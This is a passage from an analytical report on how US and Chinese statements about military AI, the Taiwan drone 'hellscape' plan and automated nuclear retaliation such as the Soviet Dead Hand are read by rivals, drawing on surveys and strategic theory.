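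### How each country's words became the other's evidence

The Third Offset was itself a response to China and Russia, which had been building better missiles and military networks. In his December 2015 speech, Work argued for it by saying that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy". He also quoted a prediction by Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, that fully robotic units might soon fight on their own.

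Chinese authors then used the Third Offset to argue for more military AI, and Xi made intelligentization an official goal. American worries about China's progress strengthened calls for a national AI strategy, and the White House launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019. By 2020, according to Dahm, PLA authors were citing the Pentagon's new AI strategy, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the findings of a congressional commission on AI as evidence that the United States wanted to dominate the field. The commission had also hosted Esper's speech about Chinese drones.

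This exchange can mislead both governments about how much evidence they have. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will decide future wars, then reads a Chinese general who says that it will. The official considers the general three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The official's estimate should rise to 75% if the general reached this view independently, but stay at 50% if the general was only repeating Work's speeches, because the official has already heard that American argument.

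Even if the PLA borrowed the idea for a swarm from an American speech, the US Navy would still have to defend its ships against any swarm the PLA built.

### Chinese writing up to 2026

The PLA's interest has outlasted the Third Offset. A March 2026 RAND paper, which reviewed PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025, found that the PLA saw AI as central to its goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) reports that the PLA now wants to develop its information networks and its AI at the same time instead of one after the other. Chinese authors still hope to "overtake on the curve", a racing metaphor for passing a leader when technology changes direction. They also still use American concepts such as the OODA loop, and an article published in March 2026 explained how AI could improve each of its steps.

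Chinese experts no longer rely only on speeches to judge American military AI. Yuan cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as evidence of how deeply armed forces have integrated AI. Chinese analysts also worry that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, which would be a more serious threat than anything Hagel announced in 2014. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao conclude that China must strengthen its own capabilities for AI-enabled warfare while promoting international rules. They are responding to American military AI as a whole, so their article can't show how much officials' statements added to their concern.

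There is little evidence so far for Work's hope that copying American methods would loosen authoritarian governments' control over their armed forces. Chinese military writers do emphasize skilled people and human-machine cooperation, which Work had expected authoritarian states to neglect. But Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found in *China and the Ethics of Military AI* that the Chinese debate prioritizes human control led by the Communist Party. The PLA appears to have adopted the American idea of humans and machines working together without the independence for junior officers that Work thought would come with it.

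## Announced drone swarms and the defence of Taiwan

The Third Offset was a broad plan for competing with China and Russia. Since August 2023, American officials have also spoken publicly about using drones to counter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Chinese officials have answered some of these statements directly, so it is easier to tell what Beijing noticed.

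### What denial gains from publicity

*Deterrence by denial* means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens harm that the attacker would suffer even if it won, such as bombing its cities. A plan to sink a Chinese invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait is an example of deterrence by denial. It can deter only if Chinese leaders know about it, but the more they know, the better the PLA can prepare.

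An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose Chinese leaders value a successful invasion at 100, a failed one at −100 and peace at 0, so invading is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. They put that chance at 60% if the American drones do not work and 30% if they do. They will therefore not invade if they think the chance of the drones working is above one in three. Suppose the announcement also gives the PLA time to build jammers, which raise its chance of success against working drones from 30% to 45%. The leaders will then hold back only if they think the chance of the drones working is above two in three.

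An official would therefore want Beijing to believe that the drones work but not to learn how they work. Robert Work had the same aim with the Third Offset.

### Replicator's number and deadline

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator Initiative. She promised that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Officials seldom attach both a number and a deadline to a claim about military AI. But the Pentagon kept many of the purchases secret, so outsiders could not easily count them. According to American press reports, it had delivered only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over the work.

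The shortfall gave Chinese analysts a reason to discount the next American deadline. Production was still a problem a year later. 愛傳媒's *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口 無人機塞滿台海能讓習近平不敢開戰？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an article in *The Economist*, reported that the United States planned to buy 200,000 low-cost drones by 2027 but was short of parts made outside China and slowed by testing. It cited Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, as saying that most American uncrewed vehicles were still experimental and few had reached mass production.

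### Paparo's "hellscape" and the replies

After Hicks announced a purchasing programme, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, described how he might use such weapons. In June 2024 he told a *Washington Post* columnist that he wanted to use classified capabilities to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". He said this would make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" and give the rest of his forces time to act. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study of Chinese reactions for the US Naval War College, dates the command's first use of the word "hellscape" to August 2023.

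Paparo was promising a delay, which is more modest than the word "hellscape" suggests. Infobae's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), a Spanish version of the *Economist* article, describes the plan as it stood two years later in much the same way. Cheap drones in the air, on the surface and under water would increase China's losses and buy time for American ships and aircraft to arrive, but they would not stop an invasion.

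The plan also gives American engineers a reason to build autonomous weapons, because China would probably jam the drones' radio links, and a drone that loses its link must operate autonomously or abort its mission. Infobae describes drones that would navigate without outside signals and recognize images, some with onboard AI that could rank targets, evade countermeasures and coordinate attacks. Better Chinese jamming would make autonomy more attractive, even if neither government wanted machines to choose targets.

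Wu Qian, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, responded publicly that summer. Ajirotutu (2024), in *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow*, translates him as saying that people who call for turning others' homes into hellscapes "must first be prepared to go to hell themselves". He also called the American idea "extremely deranged", or "extremely psychotic" in Easton's translation. The ministry had clearly noticed Paparo's remark, but Wu did not say whether the drones would work.

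Later replies did address American capabilities. Another spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, said that Taiwan would gain nothing by buying American drones, because the PLA had better technology, more production capacity and larger stocks. Du Wenlong, a former PLA officer who comments on military affairs in state media, called the plan a "placebo" for Taiwan's authorities. He said the United States could not build enough drones, because 75% of the world's drone components came from China. *The Economist* also found that Americans were struggling to replace Chinese parts, which gives some support to the claim about production. Zhang's claim about better technology is much harder to check.

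Late in 2024, Paparo said at the Brookings Institution that drones would contribute to the defence of Taiwan but would not decide the outcome. Chinese media presented this as a retreat. The military analyst Zheng Jiwen said that China's progress in drones had caused Paparo to adjust the strategy. Ajirotutu found no American reporting of such a change, and there may not have been one, because Paparo had given the drones a supporting role from the start. But Paparo's clarification let Chinese commentators claim that China's weapons had deterred the United States.

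In April 2025, Paparo told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Chinese military pressure on Taiwan had risen by 300% in 2024 and that the PLA's manoeuvres around the island were rehearsals. Much of that year came before the "hellscape" interview, so the interview cannot have caused the whole rise. The figure suggests that talk of drones had not persuaded the PLA to ease its pressure, which is unsurprising because Paparo had threatened an invasion fleet and said nothing about attacking patrols or exercises.

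### The announcements of 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which contained the "AI-first" pledge, listed seven priority projects, including Swarm Forge, which brings combat units and technology developers together to try new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy also argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that might not do what its makers intend. A Chinese planner could reasonably have found this more worrying than "hellscape", because it described how much risk the Pentagon would accept across all its AI. In March, China's defence ministry warned of a future like the *Terminator* films.

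The Autonomous Warfare Command began as a proposal in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would allow the Pentagon to create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. On 2 July, *PLA Daily* published a short assessment by Xie Hao of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing. Xie, who did not mention Taiwan, wrote that the United States had some advantages in uncrewed technology but that its services coordinated badly and used different standards. He thought the command would help the services fight together but would also create uncontrollable risks and might intensify a global AI arms race.

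When Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, he said it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which generally include buying and developing equipment. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reported this by the next morning in Beijing. It cited *The Wall Street Journal* on a Pentagon request for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare. The $74 billion covers a broader category than the roughly $54 billion sought for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. China News Service also summarized foreign coverage, and neither agency included comment from a Chinese official.

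At the end of October, China.com carried an analysis by the military commentator Zhang Xuefeng, who expected the command to coordinate the purchase and use of uncrewed systems across the services. He wrote that it could in theory open in October 2027, but that Washington still had to settle legal questions and choose a suitable four-star officer, and that running all the systems together might take longer. American reporters identified the same obstacles, so at least one Chinese commentator understood that the command had been announced but was not yet operating.

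The Chinese defence ministry is not known to have replied to Hegseth's speech, although a spokesman may have answered a question about it at a press conference. The "hellscape" remark had drawn a fierce official response, while a new command and a very large budget request drew sober commentary. The reactions may have differed partly because Paparo named Taiwan and used an insulting image, so a spokesman could respond without knowing anything about drones.

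### What Easton found in Chinese sources

Ian Easton's study, published by the Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute on 26 August 2026, compares official Chinese statements about Hellscape and Replicator with what Chinese military and industry experts write. Official sources were scornful. The PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" neither able nor willing to defend Taiwan. It predicted the plan would fail, partly because all of Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived.

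Many experts took the plans seriously and saw the use of large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war. Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that published Easton's study, contrasts senior officials and prominent PLA-affiliated commentators, who derided the plans, with defence-industry professionals, who seemed much less dismissive.

The spokesmen and the experts were addressing different audiences. An official who admitted that American drones might sink a Chinese fleet would encourage Taiwan and embarrass the PLA. An engineer writing for colleagues can discuss the danger more openly, but may have a commercial motive. A specialist at a company that makes naval lasers, for example, has a reason to conclude that every warship needs one. The experts' articles are therefore better evidence of how China's commanders see the threat than the spokesmen's insults are, though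 they do not prove that the commanders are worried.

Some Chinese observers thought Hellscape was a strategic ploy as well as a plan for fighting. In their view, Washington wanted to weaken China's determination to act against Taiwan, make China spend heavily on defences and force it to keep reacting to American moves. The first supposed aim is deterrence, which American officials acknowledge. The second, which strategists call *cost imposition*, fits American officials' own argument that cheap drones can exhaust an enemy's expensive interceptors.

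The belief that the Pentagon announces drone swarms to make China overspend could push China's response in either direction. One analyst who holds it may advise the PLA to spend less on countermeasures. Another may see the ploy as proof of American hostility and want the PLA to spend more, as the spiral model would predict. If the Pentagon does hope to make China overspend, it has little reason to correct Chinese analysts who overestimate its drones, and Chinese analysts have a reason to distrust what it says about those drones.

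Easton reports that Chinese experts have proposed that the PLA develop lasers for its ships, improve its intelligence and electronic warfare, and attack American supply lines. Lasers need power instead of a stock of missiles, so they could shoot down many drones cheaply, although fog and rain weaken the beam. Electronic warfare would cut the drones' links or confuse their navigation. Attacks on supply lines would stop drones from reaching the strait, but they could require strikes on ships or bases far from Taiwan, which could widen the war.

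Easton concludes that China's "vociferous words", if they reveal anything, show that Communist Party authorities find the ideas behind the two plans disquieting but are probably not convinced that the Americans have made them work. The claim that they are unconvinced is the more persuasive, because they had good reason to doubt a programme that had missed its target. Harsh language alone is weak evidence that they were disturbed, although the experts' proposals make this more plausible.

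### What the PLA has bought and practised

Displays, purchases and exercises are better evidence of the PLA's preparations to fight drones than experts' proposals are. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, five months after Paparo's interview, the state-owned companies Norinco and CASIC displayed new anti-drone weapons. According to Ajirotutu, the makers claim these can destroy a drone's electronics from up to three kilometres away, and CASIC said its system could handle 10,000 targets at once. The PLA also showed a naval laser, the LY-1, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Neither display proves that the weapons work in battle, and companies would have needed to start developing them well before Paparo's interview.

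The Cipher Brief reports that China issued 205 procurement notices related to counter-drone technology in 2024 and has more than 3,000 manufacturers of anti-drone equipment. It also describes a summer exercise in which the PLA stopped only 40% of incoming drones, which led planners to redouble their efforts. In early 2026, the PLA publicized more training with and against drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026).

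The 40% figure shows why better defences would matter so much to Paparo's plan. The table gives how many drones an attacker would have to send for 60 to get through.

| Share of drones the defenders stop | Drones needed for 60 to get through |
|---|---|
| 40% | 100 |
| 70% | 200 |
| 90% | 600 |
| 95% | 1,200 |

If the PLA went from stopping 40% of drones to stopping 90%, the United States would need six times as many drones to do the same damage. The table assumes that defenders stop the same share of drones regardless of the swarm's size, but they could run out of missiles, so a very large swarm might do better than these figures suggest. It is also unclear how closely the drones in the exercise resembled those the United States would use.

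All this activity is consistent with the claim that American announcements worried the PLA, but the war in Ukraine explains it at least as well. Chinese officers have watched drones destroy Russian and Ukrainian forces since 2022, and would have reason to want defences against drones even without Paparo's statements. *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025) calls the war a real-world "laboratory" for the PLA, and Jamestown Foundation's *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow* connects Chinese analysts' interest in stopping swarms with lessons from Ukraine. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, trace how the PLA has used those lessons to change its training, procurement, hardware and units.

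The PLA was interested in swarms before the United States announced Replicator in August 2023. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, mentions a swarm patent application by a PLA-affiliated applicant in 2009. By 2020 the PLA was discussing how one command post could coordinate dozens of drones, and in 2021 it identified swarms as an area where it might surpass the United States. Its more recent systems include Atlas, whose launcher carries 48 drones and whose command vehicle can coordinate 96, according to Chinese state television. China has also converted more than 200 old J-6 fighters into attack drones. These projects may have grown faster after the Replicator announcement.

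ISW's findings also complicate Easton's. The Chinese experts in Easton's study respected the idea of using cheap drones in large numbers, but ISW found that parts of the PLA were playing down cheap, simple drones and still preferred sophisticated ones that could survive a battle and coordinate with AI. If Paparo's plan had changed PLA thinking deeply, one might expect the PLA to be training large numbers of operators for small attack drones and setting up drone companies in its ordinary brigades. ISW lists both as signs to watch for. But it relied on public Chinese sources and did not attempt a complete review, so it may have missed some purchases.

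### Has the threat deterred Beijing?

China has not invaded Taiwan in the three years since August 2023, but this is almost no evidence that the announcements worked. Suppose the chance of an invasion each year were 2% without them and 1% with them. Three years of peace would then be 94% likely without the announcements and 97% likely with them. Other things could also have kept the peace, such as Xi's purges. They have left the Central Military Commission with two members, including Xi, instead of seven, and according to *The Economist* they may have made China less certain to reach its goal of being able to invade by 2027.

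A better test is whether the announcements could have changed what Chinese leaders believed. Paparo's threat contained two claims, that the United States would fight for Taiwan and that its drones would delay an invasion. The PLA already believed the first. *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow 2025) examines Chinese military writing on how to counter American intervention in Asia. PLA analysts assume that American forces would intervene in a war over Taiwan and might even strike the Chinese mainland. They have assumed this for decades, including years when Chinese observers increasingly saw American power as declining.

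Wuthnow therefore sees little deterrent value in switching to "strategic clarity", an open American commitment to defend the island. By the same reasoning, an admiral who implies that his forces will fight tells PLA planners nothing new. Xi seems to share the planners' view, but Wuthnow warns that China's civilian leaders might one day think American intervention less likely than their officers do. Those leaders would then most need convincing, but they are probably less likely than PLA planners to study an admiral's interview.

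Chinese leaders have had other evidence to consider. On a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump questioned the logic of fighting so far from the United States and said he would use arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip with Xi, according to Infobae. By mid-September he had delayed approval of a $14 billion arms package. The president decides whether to carry out any war plan an admiral describes. If Yarhi-Milo is right that leaders rely heavily on personal meetings, Trump's remarks could have influenced Xi more than anything Paparo said about drones.

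The second claim, about what the drones can do, could have changed Chinese views more than the first. PLA analysts seem less interested in a *fait accompli*, taking Taiwan before American forces could respond, because they expect Washington to have warning and react quickly. Wuthnow thinks this could change and recommends that the United States build and demonstrate forces that could slow an invasion even with little warning. Paparo wanted the drones to slow an invasion in this way, and demonstrating them would be a costlier signal than describing them in an interview.

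The war in Ukraine has made the claim more believable. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* notes that Ukrainian uncrewed systems have kept the Russian navy from securing control of the sea, and that the PLA is highly unlikely to succeed in an invasion without control of the strait. Infobae reports that American strategists used to think an attacker needed three times the defender's firepower and now think it may need 20 or 30 times as much. Strategists who favour the plan have an incentive to believe such ratios. China's fleet and missile forces are also much larger than those Russia used against Ukraine at sea. But Chinese planners can study the Russian losses without having to trust any American official.

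The main criticism of the announcements concerns the number of drones available. Replicator missed its target, and American forces have sent some drones designed for the Taiwan Strait to the Middle East. According to Infobae, American and Taiwanese commanders were pursuing the plan quietly by September 2026. American forces had, however, tested uncrewed boats in the Philippines that April. "Hellscape" itself probably did little to change Chinese plans. It gave PLA officers and arms makers another argument for counter-drone weapons that the war in Ukraine had already made attractive, and gave spokesmen a vivid phrase to attack.

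Taiwan has since adopted the idea for its own defence, which makes it less dependent on an American president's decision. *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, proposed that Taiwan combine uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines with artillery, mines and mobile air defences. By December 2026 Taiwan was working on such a defence, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. The government has planned to buy 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 surveillance drones and 1,320 small explosive boats. A law passed in August 2026 sets aside about NT$240 billion over six years for uncrewed vehicles and related defence spending.

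Chen Ping-hui, an engineering professor who helps lead a government expert group on the drone industry, estimates that Taiwan might need 4 million drones and 10,000 sea vehicles in an intense war. Taiwan's planned purchase of attack drones is about 5% of that 4 million. Chinese intelligence can watch factories, budgets and deliveries, so it will have less need to rely on speeches to judge whether the drones exist. It will find it much harder to tell how many of them could find a ship after losing their radio link.

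## Threats of automatic retaliation and the risk of escalation

Beijing can doubt an American admiral's threat to defend Taiwan because a president would have to decide to carry it out. Nuclear threats are even easier to doubt, because a leader who attacked another nuclear power would risk having their own country destroyed, so a rival may expect them to back down. Taking part of the decision away from the leader can make such a threat more believable.

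### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how leaders can use the danger of a war that nobody would start on purpose, a method he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader takes steps that might cause a nuclear war, such as putting forces on high alert, and lets the rival end the danger by giving way. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both.

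An example with invented numbers shows when a risk of war can deter a rival. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, the rival would gain 10 by crossing a line, and the leader would lose 20 by allowing it. No sane leader would choose war to avoid losing 20. But a 1.5% risk of war means an expected loss of 15 for each side, which is less than the leader would lose by allowing the move and more than the rival would gain from it, so only the leader would accept the risk. If the rival stood to gain 30, only a risk above 3% would deter it, but the leader would not accept more than 2%.

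RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* points out that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders stay in full control of their forces, a high alert adds little real risk of war. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2022) attribute part of this risk to leaders themselves, who differ in self-control and tolerance for risk. But they note that, without a doomsday machine, someone must still consciously choose to use nuclear weapons.

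Automating retaliation removes much of a leader's choice about whether to carry out a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, and the other driver can see that. A computer does not take into account that launching would be suicidal unless somebody has programmed it to, so giving it the decision commits a leader more firmly than a public promise does. However, people still have to build the system and switch it on, and they may keep a way to override it. A rival that suspects a hidden override must again guess what a person would do.

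Automation also creates a danger that the rival cannot avoid by complying. If a system had a 0.1% chance each day of launching by mistake, the chance of a mistaken launch over a 30-day crisis would be about 3%, even if the rival obeyed every demand. The rival's reason to obey is the *extra* risk it would run by crossing the line, so an unreliable system can frighten the rival without persuading it to comply.

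Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, considered the most extreme form of automatic retaliation, a machine that would destroy humanity if anyone attacked its owner. In a passage printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that many people would see building one as the most provocative thing a country could do short of an attack. He also thought such a machine unacceptable because a failure would kill too many people "too automatically".

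### How the Soviet Dead Hand worked

The Soviet Union built something closer to this than any other country is known to have done. Its system, Perimeter, is better known as the "Dead Hand". Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and described these steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station part of the codes that unlock the nuclear missiles. This switches the system on.
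2. Instruments at the station check whether it can still communicate with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If communication has broken down and the instruments detect explosions, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles (970 km) away.
4. These command rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order.
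5. The nuclear missiles that receive the order launch without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed a retaliatory launch on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and considered the test unremarkable.

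Accounts differ on what Perimeter left for people to do. Blair wrote that a small team had to be at the radio station to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 article in *Wired*, similarly describes a single man with a launch button. If that man could refuse, Perimeter moved the decision to attack from the Kremlin to someone whose leaders were probably dead, rather than fully automating it.

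Soviet insiders disagreed even more. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, printed interviews with officers and weapons designers. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake might set off the system, he said that it was not on and that Moscow would activate it only in a crisis.

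Nine months later the designer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on strategy, also said the Staff had dropped the idea because automation could start a nuclear war by accident.

These accounts conflict mainly over the sensors. The existence of the command rockets is fairly certain, and officers could also launch them by direct order. According to *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a blog post on the interview with the Central Committee adviser Vitalii Kataev, leaders first had to unblock the automatic trigger. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several interviewees described the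 trigger as deployed, but leave open whether it ever became fully operational. The 1984 exercise doesn't settle the matter, because it could have tested the rockets without testing the sensors.

### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

A doomsday system cannot frighten an attacker who does not know about it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirizes this problem with a Soviet leader who had planned to announce his machine the Monday after the attack. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019), Moscow likewise kept all information about its Perimeter system top secret for many years. The commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed only in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty, 18 years after Blair described it in the *New York Times*.

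Danilevich recalled that everyone from the Soviet defence minister down publicly repeated that a single American nuclear weapon would bring a full nuclear response. He said these statements were propaganda, and that if the Americans had used one weapon, the leadership would have "gathered together to discuss what to do". Soviet leaders therefore threatened an automatic response they did not intend to make, and they kept secret the equipment that might have made a response automatic.

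One explanation is that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later argued that it gave them time. A leader who saw a possible attack on a radar screen could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Without it, the leader might have launched at once in response to a false alarm. A system with this purpose doesn't need publicity, but the only evidence outsiders have of the purpose is the testimony of former insiders.

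Secrecy has since allowed rumours about Perimeter to spread. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that its core now runs on AI software. Moscow doesn't have to prove or deny these reports, so a rival should treat them as very weak evidence. Perimeter also hasn't ended talk of striking first. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a translation of a Russian news report, includes a claim that Moscow had modernized the system. In the same report, a retired general of the rocket forces said that American missile deployments in Europe would force Russia to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack.

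### What British voters and legislators said they would do

No government is known to have publicly threatened a rival with a nuclear launch system it had just switched on, so Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, used experiments to study such threats. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then surveyed two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament.

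In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read an ambiguous threat. Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but did not mention using nuclear weapons. Participants then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO had used missiles or strike aircraft against those forces. In one version Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public each read one version, while MPs read both in random order.

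Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous one. In the first public study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Fear of an accidental launch |
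|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% "strongly opposed" crossing it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

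The first public study told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the second, a harder test, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence because a real system might include an override. The effect on willingness to cross the line then became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a small change in how an official describes a machine may matter a good deal.

MPs found the threats less convincing than the public did. Their average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon was 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the human-controlled one and 39.1% after the automated one. Yet the automated threat cut the share of MPs willing to cross the line by 13.3 percentage points compared with the ambiguous one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain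 with it, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

The explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, both kinds made the public see Russia as more threatening, want higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less, as the spiral model predicts. These effects were not significantly larger for the automated threat than for the human-controlled nuclear threat, possibly because alarm was already near its maximum. The MPs did not answer these questions, so it is unknown whether the threats would have affected them in the same way.

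The public and the MPs also differed in their fear of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have had more faith that a government would test such a system before using it. They also suggest that fear of accidents could help the country making the threat by making its rival more eager to back down. But their question was about a launch even though NATO had not crossed the line. In the first study, automation raised fear of such a launch by about as much as it raised the expected risk from crossing the line. Giving way would therefore have reduced the risk by hardly any more than under a human-controlled threat. By Schelling's logic, automation should not have made people more willing to give way, but it did. They may have been reacting more to the general horror of the situation than to the difference between the two risks.

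### From a survey to a real threat

The experiments isolate the effect of automation in a way no historical case could, because members of the public were randomly assigned a threat to read. They also make the threat much easier to believe than a real one would be. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, whether the system was on would be the hardest thing to find out. If people thought the chance of that was only 30%, the 12.3-point advantage in the first public study might shrink to about 4 points.

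The respondents also answered alone and at no risk to themselves. The results concern a detailed threat with a clear condition attached, whereas officials' public statements about automated weapons are usually much vaguer.

### Medvedev, Trump and two submarines

The closest real case began as a quarrel on social media. On 28 July 2025, President Trump cut Russia's deadline for ending the war in Ukraine from 50 days to 10 or 12. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, replied that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. In a post on 31 July, Trump called him a "failed former President", told him to "watch his words", and referred to the "dead economies" of Russia and India.

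Medvedev answered on Telegram that day. He told Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. In Russian, he ironically described it as something that does not exist in nature, which many English reports translated as "fabled". He did not say that Russia had switched on the system or name a condition that would trigger it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's terms, this was much closer to the ambiguous threat than to the automated one.

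On 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. A rival could not check his claim. The Pentagon gave no details, and no outside observer is known to have confirmed that either submarine changed course. American missile submarines are always on patrol and can hit Russia from far away, so moving two of them would have changed little militarily.

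The Kremlin played down the exchange. On 4 August its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said American submarines were on combat duty anyway and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric. That day Russia also announced it would stop observing its self-imposed limits on deploying intermediate-range missiles, but it blamed American deployments and had been warning of this for months. Trump and Putin met in Alaska on 15 August. The exchange had raised tensions for a few days without any known change in Russian forces.

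Trump clearly treated Medvedev's remark about the Dead Hand as hostile, but there is little sign that the automation in particular bothered him. In a television interview on 1 August, he said that the word "nuclear" made his eyes light up. In June, Medvedev had said that several countries were ready to supply Iran with nuclear warheads, which had nothing to do with the Dead Hand. Trump accused him of using the word "nuclear" casually and boasted about American nuclear submarines. By the end of July, the two men were also feuding, and there was a deadline over Ukraine. Trump would probably have responded the same way to a nuclear threat made in the same tone without any mention of automation.

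Medvedev's words were also poor evidence about Perimeter. According to Ryabikhin, only three Russians have the briefcases that send permission to use nuclear weapons: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. At least two of them must send the code, and Medvedev holds none of these posts. He also threatens the West so often that any one threat reveals little. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reports that Medvedev said in a November 2026 article that Russia sometimes had an "obligation" to use nuclear weapons.

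### How claims of machine speed can cause escalation

Claims about autonomous conventional weapons can also make a crisis more dangerous, even if they aren't meant as threats. Officials often boast that AI will help their forces find and attack targets faster than an enemy can react. A rival that believes them may decide that its own officers no longer have time to ask permission to fire.

An admiral might announce drones that can attack within 30 seconds of finding a ship. If a rival captain needs three minutes to get approval to fire, the captain's superiors may approve firing in advance. The crew could then shoot at an approaching drone instead of having to report it first, even if the drone has only strayed off course. This could happen even if the drones are much slower than the admiral said.

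Machines that carry out orders quickly can give people more time to decide. Korobushin said that Soviet radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warheads landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and missiles in their silos could be ready in 60 seconds, so leaders had more than ten minutes to decide. Machines that make the decision themselves take that time away. When an official boasts only of "machine speed", a rival has to guess whether machines will carry out human orders faster or make the decision themselves.

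Such boasts can also make striking first more attractive. Suppose a commander expects to lose 40 ships if their own side starts a war and 100 if the enemy does. Considering only these losses, attacking makes sense once the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%. If the commander then believes the enemy's claim that its new swarm could sink 200 ships in a surprise attack, the threshold falls to 20%. Yet the enemy may be no more hostile than before, and may have described the swarm only to deter an attack.

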